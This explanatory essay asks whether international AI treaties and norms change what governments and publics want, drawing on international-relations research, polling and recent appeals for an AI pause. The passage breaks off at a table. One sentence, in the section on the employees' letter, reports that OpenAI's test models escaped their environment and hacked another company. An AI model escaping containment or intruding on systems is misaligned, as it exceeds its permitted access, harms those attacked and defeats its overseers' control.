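# Do international treaties and norms change what governments and publics want on restricting AI development?

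## What would it mean for a norm to change preferences about AI?

International treaties and declarations set limits on what states may do. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether they also change what states want. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers and campaigners propose an international agreement to restrict the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One argument for such an agreement is that once states write a norm of restraint into an agreed text, governments and citizens will see restraint as more feasible and more desirable, and support for it will grow. Sceptics reply that treaties mostly record what the signatories already wanted, or that they work by changing what each side expects of the other.

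### What a treaty could change in one voter

Suppose an American voter says, "I would back a pause if China paused too." The two countries then sign a treaty that pauses the training of more powerful AI models, and she starts to back the pause. Her preferences have changed if she now cares more about the dangers of AI or less about beating China. They haven't changed if she has the same concerns as before and backs the pause only because she now believes China will stop.

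Political scientists make the same distinction for states. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Moravcsik defines a state's preferences as its ranking of the outcomes that international politics might produce, and distinguishes them from the bargaining positions and policy goals of everyday diplomacy. Policies usually depend on other states' strategies, but preferences in his sense do not. A preference is therefore an actor's ranking of outcomes, while an expectation is its belief about what others will do, including whether they will keep an agreement.

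Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the voter gives a score of 4 to the outcome in which both countries pause, 3 if only China pauses, 2 if neither does and 0 if only the United States does. Let p be the probability she gives to China pausing. The expected score is then 4p if the United States pauses and 3p + 2(1 − p) if it doesn't, so she backs an American pause when p is above two thirds. If a treaty with inspections raises p from 0.3 to 0.8, she switches to supporting the pause even though her scores haven't changed. Now suppose that p stays at 0.3, but the debate around the treaty convinces her that an unrestrained race, in which neither country pauses, is the worst outcome, and she lowers its score from 2 to −1. The expected score without an American pause is now 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is always less than 4p, so she backs the pause even if she is certain that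 China will not pause. News that China had cheated could end her support in the first case, but not in the second, where it rests on her new ranking of the outcomes.

Some real voters sound more like the second case. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), rejects the argument that Americans have to do something because the Chinese are doing it.

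The line between beliefs and values is less clear than the arithmetic suggests, though. If the voter now dreads a race because she has learned that it is more dangerous than she thought, one could say that only her beliefs have changed. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe the standard theory, in which an agent's fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes stay fixed and new information changes only the derived preferences over actions. The same reasoning applies to governments. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) becomes a state's most self-interested strategy once the cost of losing control of AI is high enough relative to the model's other parameters. A government that revises its estimate of that cost can change course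 without becoming less selfish. For questions of AI policy, researchers can observe the coarser ranking of racing against pausing, and a treaty that changed this ranking would have done much of what its advocates claim, even if nobody's fundamental preferences had changed.

Dietrich and List propose a way for preferences to change without new facts. In their model, a person considers only the salient properties of each option and prefers the option whose salient properties rank higher. The ranking of properties stays fixed, but which ones are salient can change. After an attack of gallstones, someone may choose food by how healthy it is and stop caring how rich it tastes. A treaty could plausibly work the same way. If a treaty bans training very large models, doing so now breaks an agreement, and a voter who starts to notice that property may rank the options differently.

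A treaty can also change what people think is feasible without changing what they prefer. Hausman (2012), in *Game Theory and Consequentialism*, summarises game theory as explaining behaviour by preferences, beliefs and the constraints that determine which choices are feasible. A voter may prefer a joint pause on AI development to every other policy but never ask for it, because she thinks no president could secure one. If governments then sign a treaty, she learns that a pause was possible, and her demand for one may rise sharply even though her ranking of the policies hasn't changed.

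### Norms, texts and law

A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a given kind ought to behave. The "ought" separates a norm from a habit, and researchers can look for evidence of it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States kept using the mines but felt compelled to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treat whether a norm exists as a separate question from whether anyone's conduct has changed.

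A norm has to be shared, so nobody can create one just by announcing it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, notes that the United States preached against commercial cyber espionage, but a norm began to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on. She also separates norms from principles, which state a goal without assigning anyone a duty. "AI should be safe" is a principle. "A company must not train a model above a certain size until an outside evaluator has cleared it" could become a norm if enough of the relevant companies and governments came to hold it.

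Finnemore observes that people can feel bound by a norm without liking it, which complicates the claim that norms change preferences. Most would not choose to wear a necktie, she writes, but they put one on when the occasion demands it, and states likewise conform to keep their standing in a group. A government could slow its AI programme for that reason while still wishing it did not have to.

Codification means writing a norm into an agreed text, whether a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. Governments can codify a norm without widely sharing the belief behind it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which signed the convention on eliminating discrimination against women. Norms can also be strong without any agreed text.

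Texts themselves differ in how legal they are. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measure this on three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties hand to a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules or settle disputes. The dimensions can vary independently, as some of the examples that Abbott and colleagues classify show:

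| Agreement or arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

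A rule can score high on paper and still be soft. Most arms control agreements, for example, include a clause, copied from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, that lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. An order to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

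The three dimensions describe an agreement's form, not its content or effects. A declaration that binds nobody could contain word for word the same limits on AI as a treaty. Abbott and colleagues deliberately keep compliance out of the definition so that researchers can ask whether legal form makes states comply. They leave open whether binding form makes a substantial difference in practice, at least where little authority goes to a third party, but they take how carefully states word their agreements as a sign that governments think it does. One reason it might, they argue, is that once a commitment is a legal rule, a state can no longer legitimately argue about it purely in terms of interest or power. But they also hold that non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states expect of one another and lead to harder agreements. The declarations that make up much of AI diplomacy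 so far are therefore weak law, but they are still relevant to whether norms change preferences about AI.

### Restraint covers very different policies

Restraint on AI means deliberately limiting the development of more capable systems. A mild form requires developers to pass safety tests before they train or release a model. A stronger form limits compute, the computational power used in training. A conditional pause stops the training of more capable models until a condition is met, such as proof of safety or a matching pause by a rival, and a ban stops it indefinitely.

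These policies differ in kind as well as in strength. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap on training compute below the amount developers commonly use would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. An agreement also needs terms for relaxing or ending the limits. Finke distinguishes a condition for raising the cap from one that ends the agreement for good. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up when the period begins, specifies when development can safely resume. Other writers he surveys would never allow certain levels of capability, so they would want no condition for ending the agreement. Two people who tell a pollster they favour "limits on AI" may disagree about nearly all of these details.

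Support for one kind of restraint doesn't reliably predict support for another. In a Quinnipiac University poll that El Balad reported in *استطلاع: 86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards. But when the options included both a pause and a slowdown, only 30% chose the pause, while 47% chose the slowdown. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban. A treaty might raise support for testing without raising support for a pause, and researchers who asked only about "regulation" would miss the difference.

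### Whose preferences, and how anyone can observe them

Moravcsik describes representative institutions as a "transmission belt" that carries the preferences of individuals and groups into state policy, and he stresses that every government represents some people more fully than others. A treaty could therefore shift public opinion without changing policy, or persuade a few officials while the public takes no notice. Researchers need separate evidence for the public, legislators, officials and leaders, and each kind of evidence can mislead.

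Polls are the usual evidence of what publics want. Fox News warns in its own poll on AI regulation that question wording and order can influence results. Separate questions also do not force people to rank their goals. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey in which most registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if they made America less competitive, and most also wanted to keep America's lead in AI. Voters may sincerely want both, but their answers do not show which goal they would give up if they had to.

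Legislators' votes don't always show what they want. A senator can safely vote for a pause that she knows will fail, or vote against one she likes because her party asked her to. Leaders' speeches are often bargaining positions. President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI down because of concerns that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even taken at face value, that objection leaves open whether he would prefer a slowdown by both countries to a race. Budgets are harder to fake than speeches, but they are ambiguous too. A government that doubles its spending on AI may want a race, or it may dread one and expect it anyway.

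Researchers can address this by asking about beliefs and preferences separately. The Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, asked Americans which country leads in developing AI; 36% named China, 12% named the United States, and a third were not sure. This question measures what people believe about the rival separately from whether they want to beat it. Someone who thinks China is ahead might or might not expect it to keep an agreement, so that belief needs its own question.

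### What an experiment adds to a poll

Even a well-designed poll records opinion without showing what caused it, and asking the same people twice helps only a little. America's New Majority Project asked voters whether they preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support rose 14 points to 33%. The China argument may have changed their minds, but they had also just heard a one-sided prompt and were answering the same question a second time, and some may have guessed what the pollster wanted to hear.

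A survey experiment deals with much of this by giving randomly chosen groups different information. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the information, within a margin of error. In a simple version, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked respondents to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model they had come to believe was conscious in some sense, and to rate their support for the project on a five-point scale. One group heard that safeguards were in place, another heard that there were none, and a control group provided the baseline.

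Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more elaborate design, a conjoint experiment. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, varying whether each put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Comparing the choices across many pairs shows how much each feature affects a proposal's appeal. The study can therefore show whether people like a proposal more when it is international, but not whether an international agreement, once it exists, makes people more supportive of restricting AI.

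A treaty's effect on support for restricting AI is the difference between support with the treaty and what support would have been without it. This is easy to confuse with support for the treaty itself, since both are expressed as percentages. If 70% of a country's people favour a treaty to pause frontier training, but the same 70% would have favoured a pause anyway, the treaty has no effect on support for a pause. An unpopular treaty, on the other hand, might raise support for a pause from 20% to 35%. A rise after signing would not prove that the treaty caused it, because a frightening accident could produce both. Higher support in countries that signed would not prove it either, because states whose citizens already want restraint are the most likely to sign.

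To test whether a treaty changes preferences, researchers could tell one random group that a treaty limiting frontier AI is in force, tell another that none exists, and ask both whether they support the limits. But some voters would support limits only if China also held back, and mentioning a treaty will make many respondents more confident that it will. A rise in support could therefore come entirely from that expectation. The researchers would need to tell both groups the same thing about what China will do, then see whether the treaty still made a difference. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on frontier AI.

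## How do constructivists say norms change what states and people want?

Without such an experiment, the claim that an AI treaty would change preferences rests on theory and on the history of other norms. Most of the theory comes from constructivism, a school of international relations which holds that shared ideas and identities help shape what states want. Constructivists disagree about how this happens. Some think good arguments change officials' minds, while others think governments copy their peers or give in to activists who can cite a treaty against them. Each mechanism would leave different evidence in AI policy.

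### The life cycle of a norm

The best-known account is the "life cycle" that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998. It starts with emergence, when people or groups called norm entrepreneurs campaign for a new norm and try to persuade governments to adopt it. If enough governments do, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which many more states adopt it quickly, partly because others have. The cycle ends with internalisation, when people take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it, as most people now have with women's right to vote.

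Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was one such entrepreneur. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, a treaty to protect the wounded and medical staff in war. Commanders were used to treating captured medics as spoils, and the Red Cross had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Suffragists likewise had to persuade most women that the vote was in their interest. In both cases the entrepreneurs changed how people understood their interests rather than asking them to sacrifice them.

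Entrepreneurs also choose their words carefully. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support once they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

Most of the evidence for a tipping point comes from women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of those that existed at the time, gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure. Support for a ban on land mines spread faster, from about 60 states by May 1997 to more than 120 that had signed the Ottawa treaty by the end of that year.

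Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like these that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. They call this a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they would. Because researchers can identify the threshold only afterwards, it is of limited use to campaigners who want to know how close they are to it.

Which states adopt the norm also matters. They call a state critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without it. Britain and France, which produced land mines, were probably critical to the ban, but a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to adopt the norm. The land mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

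Once other governments have adopted a norm, a government that never wanted it may follow. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that leaders want to belong and to be well thought of, and that citizens judge their own government partly by what other countries say about it. They expect governments that are insecure about their standing to be the first to follow. Leaders can have these motives without caring about the norm's subject, so concern for reputation could largely drive a cascade. The life cycle therefore predicts real changes of preference mainly at its two ends, when entrepreneurs win over the first governments and when a later generation grows up with the norm.

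On this account, norms are usually codified before they reach the tipping point, and codification makes a cascade more likely. A written rule defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for punishing violators together. States could coordinate sanctions and inspections against Iraq after the Gulf War because rules on chemical and biological weapons already existed. But codification isn't necessary. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, as in regions without one.

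In AI policy, the sign of a cascade would be a country limiting large training runs because its neighbours have, even though it has no frontier developers and no domestic campaign for limits. Internalisation, the last stage, would show up in the professions, which Finnemore and Sikkink see as powerful carriers of norms. Medical schools, for example, train doctors to put life first. The AI norm would be internalised if engineers came to regard training a powerful model without an outside safety review as professional misconduct, whatever the law said.

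### Persuasion and social pressure

Norm entrepreneurs often calculate how to change what others want. Finnemore and Sikkink call this "strategic social construction", and they admit that theorists handle only the calculation well. Rational choice theory can model it, but not the resulting change in other people's preferences.

In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) expects officials to be more open to persuasion when they are new to a problem and hold few firm beliefs that conflict with the message. He also expects persuasion to work better when the persuader belongs to a group the officials respect and argues with them in private instead of lecturing them. In one of his cases, inexperienced Ukrainian officials in the 1990s came to accept European standards on citizenship after working with experts from the Council of Europe.

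Here, individual officials change their view of the right thing to do, which is about as close as any of these accounts comes to a change of preference. The treaty text adds little. Drafting it matters more because it brings the same officials together for months, so much of the effect could occur before anyone signs. For AI, evidence of this would be negotiators who opposed limits before the talks and afterwards argued for them inside their own ministries, where no foreign audience was watching. Such changes are more likely because many officials are new to frontier AI, but less likely because the subject has become public and partisan.

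*How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks 2004) distinguishes persuasion from acculturation, in which a state adopts the beliefs and habits of the states around it without weighing their merits. A government would be acculturated if it founded an AI safety institute because every respectable government has one, but had no view on what the institute should test. Its idea of what a state like itself does would have changed. A treaty contributes to this by providing a visible list of members, which makes nonmembers conspicuous, and its exact wording matters less. Goodman and Jinks expect acculturation to change official policy much more than practice. In AI policy, that would mean countries with very different industries adopting near-identical national strategies but employing few inspectors.

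Persuaded and acculturated officials would support the same treaty, so we can tell them apart by how they respond when other states abandon it. Persuaded officials still think the limits are right, although they may conclude that their country can't maintain them on its own, while acculturated officials no longer have a reason to support them.

Acculturation can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite work by Eyre and Suchman suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for status than for use in war. If governments come to see a frontier model as the mark of a modern state, the same wish to belong will push them to build one.

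### Promises that trap the people who make them

Persuasion changes beliefs first and conduct later. *The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 1999) describes a process that runs nearly the other way, called the spiral model. When a government represses its citizens, activists who can't get a hearing at home pass information to groups abroad, and foreign governments and organisations begin to press for change. The government first denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. It then makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners, to relieve the pressure. These concessions allow the domestic opposition to grow, and leaders who have conceded the principle must now defend themselves in its terms. Next, the government ratifies treaties and changes its laws, and eventually it follows the rules out of habit.

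In this model, a government's language changes first, then its institutions, and perhaps last its aims. Once a norm is written into a treaty, activists can point to a promise the government itself signed, which it can't easily dismiss as a foreign idea. In AI, the sign to look for would be a change in what governments argue about. For example, a government that used to reject all outside scrutiny of its AI companies might begin to argue that a particular training run was within the agreed limit.

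AI campaigners already use this tactic on companies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, quotes OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also cites the pledge that leading AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to define intolerable risks. It argues that governments should build on and enforce these commitments.

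The spiral depends on outside pressure that hurts the target state. A sequel, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), puts more weight on the gap between commitment and compliance, and lists a state's vulnerability to outside pressure among the conditions for closing it. The United States and China, where most frontier AI companies work, are among the hardest states to pressure from outside.

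### Treaties as tools for people at home

*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) examines how treaties affect politics inside the countries that ratify them. A treaty can put a subject on the government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and encourage people to organise. Simmons argues that people mobilise when they value a right and think they have a chance of winning it. Ratification can increase both, but only valuing the right more is a change in what people want. She finds the strongest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor firm autocracies, because people there have both a reason to organise and some freedom to do so.

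Codification matters more here than in the other accounts, since a lawyer can't easily sue over an unwritten norm. Evidence for this mechanism would include lawsuits, parliamentary questions and party manifestos that cite an AI treaty, and campaign groups that grow after ratification. Simmons's pattern may not fully apply to AI. Stable democracies respond weakly to human rights treaties partly because their citizens already have most of the rights, but no democracy's citizens have a long-established protection against dangerous AI development. The mechanism would be weak in an autocracy such as China, where citizens have few ways to hold the government to a treaty.

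Other constructivists also see domestic groups as central. *Constructivism and Peaceful Change*, a handbook chapter, recalls Risse-Kappen's argument that the new ideas of the late Cold War depended on domestic groups to have an effect, and that they empowered liberal internationalists in the West and inside the Soviet Union. AI campaigners are trying to work in the opposite direction, from public demand to treaty. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by popular video creators, asks the creators' audiences to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It collects American signers' postal codes so that it can direct their names to the right member of Congress.

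### Local versions of a norm

Entrepreneurs rarely get their norm adopted exactly as they proposed it. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, studied the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and found that local leaders accepted outside ideas when they could fit them to their existing beliefs. The leaders adopted the European idea of common security after adapting it to their habit of informal consultation. They rejected a proposal for members to comment on one another's internal affairs because it clashed with the principle of non-interference.

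Acharya calls this localisation, a process that changes both the norm and the people who adopt it. A written text gives everyone a common starting point, but the more precise it is, the less room it leaves for adaptation. This is in tension with the view, which Finnemore and Sikkink report, that clear and specific norms are more effective. One government might defend a limit on AI training as a way to keep social order, and another might defend it as consumer protection. That would be successful localisation if the limit were the same in both countries. If one of them kept the word "safety" but dropped the limit, the norm would have failed there.

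### Failed, contested and hollow norms

Critics have long complained that constructivists study the norms that succeeded. Researchers who look only at slavery, suffrage and land mines will find norm entrepreneurs in every case and may conclude that entrepreneurs cause success, even though failed campaigns had them too. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that many new norms never reach a tipping point. They give the example of the temperance movement, which failed internationally even though many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. To explain the difference, they draw on Keck and Sikkink's argument that norms spread best when they involve legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short.

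By that standard, AI restraint is a hard case. Many campaigners warn of human extinction, which is certainly bodily harm, but the causal chain from a training run to extinction is long, and experts dispute several of its links. A ban on AI that generates sexual images of children meets the standard much better, so its success would be weak evidence that limits on frontier development could also succeed.

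The life cycle also seems to run in one direction, but norms can decay. In *Norm Regress* (2009), McKeown argues that American officials weakened the prohibition on torture after 2001 by reversing the cycle, so that people again debated something they had taken for granted. Bob (2012), in *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics*, shows conservative networks using the same methods as the liberal campaigners they oppose. Defenders of the norms literature reply that dispute isn't always a sign of decline. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2020), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish arguments about how to apply a norm, which can strengthen it, from arguments about whether it is valid at all, which tend to weaken it. The norm behind an AI treaty is probably healthy if two signatories quarrel over whether a cluster of chips counts towards the limit, but not if one of them says that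 no country should ever slow its own research.

A harder objection to the claim that norms change preferences is that governments may learn the language of a norm and keep their old aims. Constructivists usually reply with the spiral model's argument that insincere promises still constrain governments because others can quote them. That may well be true, but it supports the claim that norms affect behaviour, not that they change what governments want. To show a change of aims, researchers would need evidence from situations where governments gain nothing by pretending, such as private records or a decision to keep the limits after outside pressure had gone.

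### How far has the norm of AI restraint come?

Three public appeals give a rough measure of support for restricting AI. Two civil society groups launched one of them, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories include over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, eleven of them former heads of state or ministers, but no governments.

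A month later, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, according to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000.

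The third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), came from employees of frontier AI companies. Its 1,171 initial signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz that endorses the employees' letter, points out that the letter was carefully worded to avoid "pause" and "shutdown" and asked only for groundwork, so people who thought it too early to intervene could still sign. The new word, "pace", spread quickly. By early September, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI were calling for initiatives to "pace the frontier" and urging the companies to agree on a framework for doing so.

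Other campaigners think it is the wrong norm. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. His group, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence and commit the country to seeking an international ban.

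Some people support several of these positions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the red lines call and the employees' letter, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But the campaign has no single rule that a government could adopt or break. The red lines organisers deliberately do not endorse specific red lines, leaving those to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Even the superintelligence statement can be read in different ways. Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

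The employees' letter is also weak evidence that anyone's preferences have changed. Its signatories write that competitive pressure stops each company and country from slowing down alone, which is a problem of expectations. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, meaning that each reader learns that others see the need and that everyone else now knows this too. Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought, but many of the signatories may have wanted the same thing a year earlier and kept quiet. Recent events may also have prompted the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its test models had escaped their environment and hacked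 another company.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". In the norm life cycle, however, a tipping point is measured by the number of states that support a norm. The closest count is the 22 national leaders who had signed a joint statement on frontier AI safeguards by 22 September 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, while a third of the UN's 193 members would be 65. Those leaders backed mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and exploring the creation of an international standards body, which is a much milder norm than a pause or a ban. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders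 made at the UN that week, but added that the situation required practical solutions.

All this evidence fits the first stage, emergence. The campaign has energetic norm entrepreneurs, organisations to work from and a few legislators who have taken up its language. To move towards a cascade, it would need a rule specific enough that violations would be clear, and a group of governments willing to write it down. The red lines organisers have proposed starting by the end of 2026 with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. They report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but a diplomat's attendance at a workshop doesn't mean their government is close to adopting a norm.

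The campaign would also need the critical states. The land mine ban cascaded without the United States, and each country that joined still cleared its own fields. A pause on frontier AI that left out the United States or China would let some of the world's most capable models keep advancing. The companies that build those models are critical in the same sense, and not all of them have backed even the mildest of the three appeals. Gold reported that when the employees' letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

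## Could a treaty produce restraint without changing preferences?

According to constructivists, a treaty or the campaign behind it changes what governments and citizens want. According to a rival account, states mostly sign treaties they would have followed anyway. When a treaty does change what states do, on this view, it does so by changing what each side expects of the other or what a government loses by breaking its word. In either case, preferences could be the same after the treaty as before it.

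### Shallow and deep treaties

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars known as the "managerial school" argued that states mostly complied with treaties even though hardly anyone punished violators. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and recommended technical help and transparency rather than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that this makes enforcement unnecessary.

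They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties in much the same way and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

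The most important feature of a treaty is therefore its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

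A treaty pausing frontier AI training would require very little change from a country with no frontier developers and a very large change from the United States or China. If a hundred countries without frontier developers signed it, compliance would be nearly perfect, but no frontier training run would stop.

### Do treaties screen or constrain?

A selection effect can make a treaty appear to cause behaviour that its members would have shown anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares the problem to a badly designed drug trial. If doctors let sick and healthy people choose whether to take a new drug, mostly the sick will take it, so comparing the health of those who took it with that of those who didn't will not show whether it works. Proper trials avoid this by assigning the drug to sick patients at random, which researchers cannot do with treaties and countries.

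Von Stein studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. By accepting it, a government promises not to restrict payments for current transactions with other countries, such as imports. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither rewards governments directly for signing nor punishes them for staying out. In yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments 26% of the time and non-signatories 76% of the time. Simmons had found in 2000 that, after controlling for measurable differences between countries, signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

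But much of the change came before countries signed. Among those that later accepted Article VIII, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged members to liberalise before urging them to sign. To von Stein, this suggested that Article VIII mostly screened for countries that had already changed. A treaty constrains a government only if the government would have behaved differently had it not joined.

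Simmons tried to remove the selection effect by adding control variables, but these account only for traits that someone has measured. They can't account for a government's "political will" to liberalise, which might lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein therefore used a selection model, which estimates together which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments and which non-signatories do. The model allows the unexplained part of the decision to sign to be correlated with the unexplained part of later behaviour, and it attributes that correlation to hidden traits instead of the treaty. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect, and that the treaty's own effect was 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and close to zero after that.

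Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied using the third method, matching. They paired new signatories with non-signatories that had similar records over the previous four years. They also looked for signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43. They also argued that most of the fall in von Stein's estimate came from other modelling choices, such as how she handled time. When they kept those choices fixed, allowing for selection lowered the first-year estimate only from about 14 points to 10.

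Matching still can't correct for traits that nobody has measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tested it on simulated data with a hidden cause and found that its estimates were off by an average of more than 40%. They then reanalysed Article VIII with a selection model that makes weaker assumptions about hidden traits, and concluded that both sides had been partly right. They estimated that signing made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely in the countries that signed, and would have made them 10.5 points less likely in the countries that didn't. This suggests that the countries facing the largest changes stayed out. The effect was smaller than Simmons had first reported, but it lasted for at least a decade.

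The treaty probably does constrain governments a little. But careful researchers using much the same data have estimated its effect at anywhere from nearly zero to 27 points, so a single study of an AI treaty's effect would deserve little trust. Simmons and Hopkins also make a theoretical point that seems to apply to AI. If governments face serious consequences for breaking a treaty, those that expect to break it will stay out, so a treaty that constrains its members will also screen them. Some governments may even change their policies early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the change before signature.

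The study that comes closest to separating a treaty's effect from a government's preferences suggests that a treaty can restrain a government against those preferences. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) looked at countries where the executive had moved from right to left, which they treat as a shift in national preferences. The shift weakened the effect of Article VIII but did not remove it. An American president who disliked an AI treaty might likewise keep to it to avoid the consequences of leaving. The parallel is limited, though, because a country that lifts its restrictions on payments doesn't have to worry much about a rival that hasn't. With frontier AI, each side's choice may depend heavily on the other's.

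### Changing what each side expects

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each country scores the four possible outcomes, and p is the probability it assigns to the other showing restraint. The numbers are invented, and each of the three columns shows a different set of preferences.

| Outcome for one country | Cautious | Tempted | Afraid of catastrophe |
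|---|---|---|---|
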